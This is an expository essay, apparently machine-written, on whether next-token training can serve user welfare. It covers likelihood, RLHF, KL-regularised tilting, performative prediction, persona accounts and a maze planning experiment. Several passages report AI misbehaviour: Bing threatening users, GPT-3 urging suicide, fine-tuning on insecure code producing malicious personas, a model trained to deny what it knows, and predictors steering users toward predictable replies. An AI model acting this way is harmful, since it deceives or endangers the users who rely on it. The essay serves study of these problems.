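# Next-Token Prediction and User Welfare: Whether They Are Compatible, and What Extra Objective Is Needed

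## Likelihood, user welfare and four senses of "compatible"

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Its developers first train it to give high probability to existing text, most of which people wrote. Assistants built on such models now answer questions about debts, marriages and symptoms, and the answers affect users' lives. User welfare means how well the user's life goes as a result of an answer, which may differ from how much the user likes the answer. The initial training does not measure user welfare. There is no single answer to whether that training is compatible with choosing answers for the good they do, because "compatible" can mean at least four different things.

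The statement "a language model only predicts text" no longer describes the assistants most people use. After the prediction stage, developers train them further, first on demonstrations of good answers and then on scores for answers they have produced themselves. It is still unclear how much the prediction stage contributes to an assistant that chooses answers by their effects, and what the later training has to add.

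### Tokens, loss and likelihood

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. They depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the strength of the connections inside the network. The weights change during training and stay fixed afterward.

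*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the training step with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The model receives "The quick brown fox", and the word that actually follows is "jumps". Suppose the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.9. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 the penalty would be 4.61, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 words would incur 10.37. The next-token loss is the average of these penalties over the training text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

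$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. Training lowers $L$. The idea is old: *RLP* (2025), a paper on training objectives, cites Claude Shannon's work of 1951 for it, and puts its staying power down to two things, the fit with the left-to-right way in which models generate text and good results across many tasks.

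Every prediction in this stage starts from the real text, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have guessed "sleeps" after "fox", the next prediction starts from "The quick brown fox jumps". *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this keeps errors from accumulating and lets the hardware process all positions of a text at once. While it trains this way, the model never completes an answer of its own, so there is no answer for anyone to read or be affected by.

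Likelihood here means the probability of a whole text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. It measures how well an answer to a given question fits the patterns of the training text, not the probability that the answer is true or helpful. Long texts have very low likelihoods. A 100-token answer in which every token has probability 0.8 has a likelihood of about two in ten billion. Saying that a model is "likely" to recommend something must therefore refer to the total probability of all the wordings that make that recommendation.

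The system writes by sampling, drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. It can instead take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

### The two stages of training

Developers call the first stage pre-training and its product a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the company's flagship model, including web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, reference works, technical documentation and source code.

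The second stage, post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on demonstrations (good answers to sample questions). The objective is still the next-token loss, so the model still imitates text, but the text now comes from people who were trying to answer well.

Reinforcement learning does change the objective. The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, an evaluator (any function, model or person that gives an output a score) scores it, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The aim is to maximise

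$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right],$$

the expected score, or reward, of the model's own outputs. The next-token loss averages over text that already exists, whereas $J$ averages over what the model writes now, and $r$ can be any score that a developer knows how to obtain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose standard recipe Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer. The training of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, mixed checkable rewards with scores from another language model, over roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

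The two objectives are closer than their formulas make them look. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which the developer samples answers from a model, discards those that score zero, trains the model on the rest with the same next-token loss used in pre-training, and repeats. This raises the score because an evaluator has selected the text. What "next-token prediction" can or cannot produce therefore depends on whether the term means the formula alone or the formula applied to text that nobody selected for its effects.

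Reinforcement learning "reshapes the attempts a model already makes", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, and cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The first stage of training therefore matters more, because the base model supplies both knowledge and the answers from which later scoring has to select.

In practice, the training stages also overlap. GPT-6 Astra's training data include synthetic text from three earlier OpenAI models and, subject to users' settings, conversations from products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI does not break the data down by stage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise counts preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the same corpus as prose and code. A model that learns to predict the output of models trained with scoring may pick up some of their habits, even if its own output is never scored. Here, "base model"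 means a model trained only with the next-token loss on a large body of text.

### Welfare and consequences

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the satisfaction of a person's desires or, in more careful versions, of the desires they would still have if fully informed. Objective-list theorists hold that it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, which on some versions benefit even a person who neither enjoys nor wants them.

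The families support much of the same everyday advice, since pain, wrecked plans and early death count as bad on all of them. They differ on comforting falsehoods. If a novelist asks whether a dull manuscript is brilliant, praise would give the novelist pleasure, but it would not satisfy the desire to have written a good book, and it would leave the novelist ignorant of something worth knowing. Any system that scores welfare has to favor some families over others in such cases, whether or not its designers notice.

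*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes between a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind the request, and the user's wellbeing, which includes long-term flourishing. Anthropic also wants the model to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, so that concern for wellbeing does not become paternalism.

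Consequences are broader than user welfare because they include an answer's effects on everyone. A letter that persuades a shop to give a refund it does not owe may be good for the user and bad for the shopkeeper. Askell and colleagues account for this by distinguishing the people on whose behalf the model acts from third parties whose interests it should still weigh. A proposal to judge answers by their consequences needs to specify whose interests count.

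### An invented case with numbers

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A user reports two days of chest tightness, blames stress and asks for breathing exercises. A model's possible answers fall into three kinds:

| Answer | Probability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A: breathing exercises only | 0.70 | −1 |
| B: breathing exercises, and a clear recommendation to get a medical check | 0.25 | +1 |
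| C: refusal | 0.05 | 0 |

Each row stands for all wordings of that kind of answer. A welfare score of zero means the user ends up neither better nor worse off than with no answer. The −1 for A is an average over everyone who might send this message. Most may be right about the stress and feel better after ten minutes of slow breathing. For a few, a heart problem causes the tightness, and an answer that agrees with their explanation delays treatment they urgently need.

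Multiplying each score by its probability and adding gives

$$0.70 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times (+1) + 0.05 \times 0 = -0.45.$$

That is the expected welfare of sampling from this model. It would also be the value of $J$ for this question if the reward $r$ were welfare. The most likely kind of answer, A, is the worst of the three, so a system that always returned it would score −1, which is worse than sampling. A system that always gave B would score +1. Because a refusal scores zero, expected welfare is positive exactly when B is more probable than A.

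Answer A responds directly to the request as the user put it, so it is not a blunder in the ordinary sense, and approval (a rating given before the effects are known) need not favour B. The refusal does no harm on this scale, but it leaves the user a full point worse off than B would have. The table shows one way in which Askell and colleagues could be right that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

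The table also leaves out effects on other people. If the user drives a school bus, the consequences of A extend to the children on board, but the welfare column covers only the user. The welfare scores are also assumed for this example. A real developer has the probabilities, or can estimate them by sampling, but needs some way to obtain the scores.

### Four questions

With the example in hand, the senses of "compatible" come apart as follows.

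1. Can a next-token predictor represent a welfare-seeking policy? A policy is a rule that fixes how probable each answer is in each situation, and a welfare-seeking one favours answers that leave users better off. (One candidate is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its scaled score and then renormalises.) The question is about the form of the machine. Could a system that emits one token at a time, using only the tokens before it, give B nearly all the probability? How anyone would find the right weights is beside the point, and mathematics should be able to settle it.

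2. Does the next-token loss reward such a policy? Take two models that differ only in how much probability they put on B. Does training prefer the one with more? This is a question about the training signal, and answering it means looking at the text as well as the formula.

3. Does the trained model hold the knowledge needed to judge welfare? In the example, it would need to register that two days of chest tightness can be a heart symptom, that people sometimes put such symptoms down to stress, and that someone with a set of exercises in hand may put off seeing a doctor. Only experiments can show whether a given model has this knowledge. Whether the model draws on it when it writes an answer is a further matter.

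4. Can likelihood and welfare both be high at once? "High likelihood" needs a yardstick here, because further training can make B the likeliest answer of a new model while its probability under the old one stays at 0.25. The natural yardstick is the reference model, the one from which an adjusted model or system starts. The question then becomes how far an assistant has to move from its reference model to serve users well. The distance presumably varies a great deal. Asked for the capital of Peru, a model's likeliest answer is probably also its most useful, whereas the numbers in the chest case pull the two apart on purpose.

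An answer for one of these senses rarely carries over to the others. The argument "It only learned to predict text, so it cannot weigh consequences" uses a claim about the loss to draw a conclusion about what the model can represent or what it knows. The opposite mistake is to infer from a model's knowledge that it will act in the user's interest. Leading systems now pass medical licensing exams, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is evidence about what they know, but it doesn't show that they will look after a patient. A cardiologist who writes soap operas may know exactly what two days of chest tightness can mean and still have the character take a deep breath and go back to work, because the plot requires it.

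## What the next-token loss rewards and what it ignores

The next-token loss favours a model whose probability for answer B in the chest-tightness case matches B's share in the text. Training raises the probability if it is below that share and lowers it if it is above.

### The best possible predictor

Suppose the training texts are draws from some distribution $q$, so that $q(x)$ is the probability of meeting the text $x$. The model gives $x$ the likelihood $p_\theta(x)$, the product of its next-token probabilities. Nothing gets lost in moving from tokens to whole texts: Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, spell out that every distribution over whole sequences corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and the reverse. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalties on a text add up to $-\log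 p_\theta(x)$. Averaging over texts, and adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log q(x)\right]}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows $q$. It does not depend on the weights, so training cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence from data to model, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so the ideal model reproduces the distribution of the text, with good and bad advice in the proportions in which people wrote them. Neither term measures what happens to a reader.

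In the chest case, suppose texts that begin with the user's message continue with A, B and C in the table's shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If we treat each kind of answer as a single outcome, a model that matches these shares has an expected loss of 0.75, all of it entropy. A model that gives B a probability of 0.90, and A and C 0.05 each, has an expected loss of 2.27. Its expected welfare is +0.85, compared with −0.45 for the first model, but it scores much worse on the loss.

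No real model reaches $q$, because the text and the network are both finite. The loss then determines which errors training corrects first, and it does not account for welfare here either. The penalty for giving the correct next token a given low probability is the same whether that token is the dose in a prescription or an adjective in a film review.

### Two worlds with the same text

Suppose two worlds contain exactly the same text. In one, the welfare scores from the table hold. In the other, they are reversed, because breathing exercises cure the tightness and the medical check tends to end in a harmful procedure. Developers in both worlds train the same network on this text, in the same order and from the same starting weights. At every step, the loss depends only on the weights and the text. The loss and its gradient, which determines how training shifts the weights, are therefore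 the same in both worlds, and the developers end up with identical models. Sampling from that model yields an expected welfare of −0.45 in one world and +0.45 in the other.

The objection that two such worlds could hardly exist is mostly right. If medical checks regularly hurt people, patients would complain, doctors would publish, and the text would differ. This narrows what the argument establishes. A trained model may well encode a great deal about consequences, but consequences affect its training only through the traces they leave in writing. Those traces are good when many people notice an effect and agree on its cause, as with burns or antibiotics, but poor when the effect is slow or private, or when it prevents the person affected from reporting it, as when someone follows bad advice from a forum and dies.

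The argument also applies beyond pre-training. A program that scores only the text will give the same score in both worlds. So will a rater who judges an answer just by reading it and whose beliefs all come from the same text. The training signal can differ between the worlds only if some part of it depends on what happened to people.

### Text that people wrote for a reader's good

Training on the next-token loss still gives a model some tendency to help, because people often write partly for the reader's good. Someone writing a first-aid leaflet, for example, wants the reader's bleeding to stop. Editors cut dangerous advice, commenters correct it, and hospitals reprint instructions that worked. To the extent that this happens, how often an answer appears in the text roughly reflects many people's judgement about what helps, and a model that matches those frequencies reflects that judgement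 too.

Developers can also change $q$ by dropping some texts and repeating others, which trains the model towards a different distribution with the same formula. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes $q$ further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, among other tasks, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. If contractors like these recommended a medical check in 90% of their replies to the chest message and split the rest evenly between A and C, the ideal model would do the same. The model that scored 2.27 on the original text would now score 0.39, the best possible.

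So the formula can produce a model that usually gives good advice, but the judgement about which advice is good has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the contractors. If developers select text by some other standard, the model's output will reflect that standard. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) explains that GPT-3's developers filtered their web text with a classifier that predicted how closely a page resembled a curated collection. A page can resemble well-regarded prose and still harm its readers. Developers could instead label texts by how things turned out for the people in them, though few texts include that information.

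Much of the web, including advertisements, scams and thrillers, is written for purposes other than the reader's good. The next-token loss rewards a model for predicting this text just as much as for predicting text written to help the reader.

### Characters and how far their care reaches

To predict such a mixture well, a model has to infer from the context what sort of author or speaker it is continuing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use this to explain chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. When a base model is given a prompt that describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue, the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. The model maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far instead of settling on one in advance, and each new sentence narrows that distribution. Their example is a game of twenty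 questions in which the chatbot claims to be thinking of an object. If the player gives up, reads the answer and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to finished assistants. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. One of their examples shows what pre-training rewards. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference that left her with little chance of getting the job. To predict this, a model needs some understanding of what David wants and what would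 hurt Linda. Like the cardiologist who writes soap operas, the model used that understanding to develop the plot.

The chest case can show what a change of character does. Assume that two kinds of adviser wrote the replies in the text, with these invented habits:

| Adviser | A: exercises only | B: exercises and a check | C: refusal | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | +0.75 |
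| Casual | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

If the user's message alone makes a careful adviser 20% likely, the mixture is again 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If a line added before the message identifies the speaker as a hospital triage nurse, and this makes a careful adviser 90% likely, the probability of B rises to 0.775 and expected welfare rises to +0.60, without any change to the weights or the loss.

But even a model that was certain that the adviser was careful would reach only +0.75, because it would also reproduce the one time in ten that careful advisers miss the danger. Shanahan and colleagues give a simpler example of this limit. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, playing a helpful and truthful assistant, will confidently name France as the champion, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have done so. Similarly, a kind doctor would recommend a drug the year before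 its side effects came to light.

A model trained on millions of authors can probably combine more knowledge than any one of them had. Shanahan and colleagues put the capacity of the whole simulator at no less than the sum of its characters' capacities. But the character who answers may not have access to all of it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches to Bob, no character lies, but the user still gets a worse answer than the model could have given.

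The other limit, which may be more serious in practice, is that the conversation itself can change the character the model plays. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft had built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine Bing, users reported that the chatbot threatened them or declared its love. Lu and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues summarise. They identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is, and found that some conversations, including emotional ones, pushed models away from the Assistant end. Such shifts are especially bad for user welfare in emotional conversations, because people in distress have the most to lose from a bad answer.

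Fine-tuning can also shift the character by accident. Training a model on incorrect answers to medical questions can make it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts, apparently because such answers are more typical of a malicious or sarcastic speaker than of a competent one. Training on insecure code can have a similar effect, but not when the prompts explicitly request insecure code. The outputs are nearly the same in both cases, but they imply different things about the speaker. Developers have no reliable way to set these traits. In a post on *persona vectors*, patterns of activity inside a network that control such traits, Anthropic calls its efforts to shape character "more of an art than a science".

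It is uncertain how much of a finished assistant the character account explains. Shanahan and colleagues apply it only to base models, and Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and write partly about its systems, say they are unsure how complete it is. One of their experiments counts against a purely predictive reading. They wrote a user message that promised a harmless probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the underlying base model typically stayed near 50% over many variants. A pure predictor would not favour the pleasanter outcome of a coin flip, so post-training had changed how the model continues the user's text as well as how it writes the Assistant's.

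### Early statements of the mismatch

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, described this problem as misspecification, a gap between what a designer intends and what they implement. They drew on an old complaint that organisations reward one thing while hoping for another. GPT-3's designers wanted useful text but trained the model on web pages full of biases and factual errors. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment by a group of doctors in which a patient asked GPT-3 "Should I kill myself?" and it replied "I think you should."

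A year later, Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of instructions well followed. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap, but most of it remained. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, which may also differ from user welfare.

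Developers still use the formula that they called misaligned, but they now apply it to different text. Kenton and colleagues warned that model outputs might leak into later training data by accident, and OpenAI now adds them on purpose. Some researchers have begun to choose pre-training text for the characters it contains. In a 2026 result reported by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found that, under the same loss, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse.

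### When predictions change what comes next

Everything so far assumes that the text is fixed before the model predicts it. Predictions about people often break that assumption. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and thereby makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that arise once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the performative risk as

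$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single case $Z$. Since $\theta$ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk. A model can predict the data better, or it can bring about data that are easier to predict.

Their toy example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of constants, a forecast of $0.5+\theta$ for heads makes the true chance of heads $0.7+0.2\theta$. At $\theta=0.25$, the forecast is 75%, heads comes up 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. At $\theta=1/3$, the forecast is 83% and heads comes up only about 77% of the time, but the error falls to 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the error more than the gap of over six percentage points between the forecast and the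 true chance raises it.

Accuracy therefore rewards influence here, whether or not that influence helps anyone. If heads stands for a patient's recovery, the exaggeration does some good, and if heads stands for a default on a loan, it pushes a few more borrowers into default. The squared error is 0.1833 either way, just as the next-token loss was the same in the two worlds with the same text. A helpful prediction can even score worse on accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting a medical condition is often to prevent it. If a warning leads to successful prevention, the prediction turns out to be false.

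Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that influence events and still match them on average. He also shows that such predictions can be nearly worthless, because they can match the outcomes perfectly on average while explaining none of the variation in them. In a footnote, he contrasts the squared error $(h(x)-y)^2$, which rewards a forecast $h(x)$ for matching the outcome $y$, with the loss $-y$, which rewards whatever makes $y$ larger. A developer who wants users to be better off has to choose something like the second loss and make $y$ a measure of their welfare.

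Ordinary pre-training does not reward influence, because the model's outputs cannot change the text on which its loss is computed. They can affect training only when they reach the web and a later model trains on them, and even then the text is fixed during each round of training. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind converges to a model that is optimal for the data that result from deploying it, provided that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to the model. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so the theorem does not cover language models.

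Models would start to gain from influencing the text they predict if developers selected them by their accuracy on data that their own outputs had shaped. Suppose a company trained an assistant to predict the user's next message and also adjusted the assistant's replies to reduce the prediction error. A user who has just learned that chest tightness can mean a heart problem might write almost anything next, while a user who has received breathing exercises will probably write "thanks". Answer A, which offers the exercises, could then score better because the user's next message is easier to predict.

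## Whether a next-token predictor can take the future into account

Developers can add user welfare to the training objective. The usual method starts with a reference model that already writes fluent answers, then trains it to earn high scores while penalizing departures from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in roughly this way. The trained model still produces one token at a time, and some researchers doubt that such a system can plan.

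### The combined objective

For a question $x$, let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the reference model's probability for the answer $y$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the answer's score. The developer looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The positive number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model: one unit of divergence has to bring in at least $\beta$ units of score to be worth it. The solution is the tilted distribution,

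$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\beta}.$$

To see why, we can substitute the definition of $p^*$ into the objective, which gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is zero when $p=p^*$ and negative otherwise, so every other distribution scores lower.

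In the chest-tightness case, take welfare as the score and set $\beta=1$. Answer A (exercises only) has its probability of 0.70 multiplied by $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.258. Answer B (exercises and a medical check) goes from 0.25 to 0.680, and the refusal C stays at 0.05. These add up to 0.987, and dividing by that total gives 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05. Expected welfare rises from −0.45 to +0.43. Other values of $\beta$ give the following, with rounded figures:

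| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected welfare | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | +0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | +0.88 | 1.07 |
| near zero | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | 1.39 |

At $\beta=1$ the objective is 0.43 minus 0.44, or about −0.01. Leaving the reference model unchanged would yield −0.45. Always giving B would yield −0.39, which is a welfare of 1 minus a divergence of 1.39.

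The last two columns show that likelihood and welfare can both be high in this case, if a divergence of about one counts as staying close to the reference model. The divergence needed to always answer with B depends on the probability the reference model gives B. If that probability had been 0.90, the divergence would have been only 0.11. If it had been one in a million, the divergence would have been 13.8. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, it also cannot produce an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, however high the answer's score.

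### From whole answers to single tokens

The tilted distribution assigns probabilities to complete answers, but the model has to choose the first token before the rest of the answer exists. Blondel and colleagues show how to convert a distribution over complete answers into next-token probabilities. The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with it. The probability of a second token, given the first, is the sum for all answers that begin with both, divided by the first sum. Repeating this for each later token gives a next-token predictor that samples from exactly the tilted distribution.

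The same conversion works on scores. Write $s$ for the text so far and $y$ for a candidate token. With $\beta=1$, the next-token predictor multiplies the reference model's probability for $y$ by $e^{q(s,y)}$ and renormalises, where

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y),\qquad V(s)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{q(s,y)}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the token's immediate reward, $s\oplus y$ is the text with the token added, and $V$ is the soft value of everything that could follow. For another $\beta$, the same equation holds once the rewards are divided by $\beta$. If only the finished answer has a score, $r$ is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the full score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this recursion the soft Bellman equation, and Blondel and colleagues derive it using only the chain rule of probability.

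A two-token case shows what the soft value does. An answer consists of a or b, followed by c or d, and the reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. The scores are 0 for ac, 0 for ad, 2 for bc and −2 for bd. Neither first token earns anything by itself, and the average score after each is zero. The soft value of a is zero. The soft value of b is $\log\left((e^2+e^{-2})/2\right)$, or about 1.3, so b gets a probability of

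$$\frac{3.76}{1+3.76}=0.79.$$

The predictor favours b because c can follow, and because the predictor itself will then choose c 98% of the time. This raises the expected score from zero to 1.52. A rule that scored b by what the unadjusted reference model would write next would give it an average of zero, from equal chances of +2 and −2, and so would not favour it.

An opening sentence in the chest case can gain probability in the same way. "Two days is long enough to take seriously" does not help the user by itself, but it becomes more probable in the tilted distribution if most answers that begin with it go on to recommend a medical check. So a system that emits one token at a time, using only the tokens before it, can favour an early word because of the words likely to follow it. The next-token format therefore allows a predictor to represent a welfare-seeking policy.

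### What the conversion costs

Converting next-token scores into whole-answer scores takes little compute, because the work grows in proportion to the length of the answer. The reverse conversion requires a sum over every possible continuation, which is about $10^{450}$ sequences for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute the soft values exactly, so developers approximate them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until the model's next-token probabilities are close to the tilted distribution. Other methods approximate that distribution while the model runs, without changing the weights.

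Blondel and colleagues bound the damage from such approximation. If $q^*$ is the correct score, $q$ the approximate one and $T$ the maximum length, the divergence between the resulting distributions is at most

$$2T\,\max_{s,y}\left|q^*(s,y)-q(s,y)\right|.$$

For answers of up to 100 tokens, errors no larger than 0.001 guarantee a divergence of at most 0.2. With errors of up to 0.01, the bound rises to 2, which is more than the divergence between the reference model and one that always gives B. The bound is pessimistic because it uses the largest error over all possible contexts, including ones the model would almost never reach. Blondel and colleagues also show that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle make the error arbitrarily small, but the theorem they rely on requires the network's internal vectors to grow with vocabulary size.

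For some distributions, the difficulty is worse than computing a large sum. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) describe a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that the correct next-token probabilities can be NP-hard even to approximate, although the rule for scoring a whole sequence is short and quick to compute. Under standard assumptions, this means that a predictor needs an impractical amount of either time or memory. In a logic puzzle, for example, checking a completed assignment of true and false values is quick, but knowing whether the first value should be "true" may require searching through combinations of the other values.

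Du and colleagues call these distributions artificial, and advice to users is probably easier on the whole. The asymmetry may still matter, because a doctor can often recognize a good finished answer more easily than she can say which opening words will lead to one. Blondel and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a network that scores finished answers can process them in both directions, while a next-token predictor has to score the current token and account for all possible continuations using only the preceding text.

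### Whether training finds the plan

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that next-token training may never teach a model the plan it needs. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that the chain rule lets a next-token predictor represent any distribution. They distinguish their objection from the popular one that small errors compound as the model writes. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. They point out that this is a failure to carry out a plan, which a program that checks the output and backtracks might repair.

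"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" attributes models' failure to plan ahead to teacher forcing, and tests this on a simple maze. Several arms of equal length radiate from a central node, and each node is labelled with a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. A person would start at the goal and trace the arm backward.

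During training, though, the model is given the true path up to the node it has to predict. From the second step on, it can find the next node by looking up the previous one in the list of connections, without locating the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first step still requires the plan. Learning the plan from that step alone is hard because a partly correct procedure does not improve the prediction. If tracing an arm takes five lookups and there are ten candidate procedures for each lookup, only one combination in 100,000 gives the right first node.

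In their experiments, the models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better on new mazes than picking an arm at random, which is right about a fifth of the time when there are five arms. Small and larger transformers both failed this way, as did Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers replaced the correct first node with a random one, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

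Models learned the task when they were trained to write the path in reverse, since every step is then a simple lookup. Some also learned it, on easier mazes, when the researchers replaced the true path in the training input with uninformative tokens, which made the cheat impossible. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that the same failure affects stories, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve.

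Blondel and colleagues reply that the problem is the difficulty of reaching the minimum loss, not the objective itself. If training could choose any function, the model with the lowest next-token loss would have token scores that already include the soft value of the future. The maze supports this, because a model that guesses among five arms has a loss of 1.61 on the first node, while a model that finds the right arm has a loss of zero. Their own experiments confirm that next-token training and whole-answer training arrive at the same minimum, but only for tiny models with small vocabularies and short sequences.

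This reply doesn't refute Bachmann and Nagarajan's main claim, because they never disputed what the ideal predictor would do. But users interact with the model that training actually produced. The two sides disagree about how closely the maze resembles ordinary text, and the most useful evidence on that question comes from attempts to make the maze learnable.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and found that a model trained only to predict the first node also fails. The cheat cannot directly explain this second failure, because the model has no later nodes to predict. Models did learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing when each arm's connections stayed together in the list and the goal came before the maze. That success is weaker than it looks because, as Frydenlund later pointed out, a model can then find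 the answer by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

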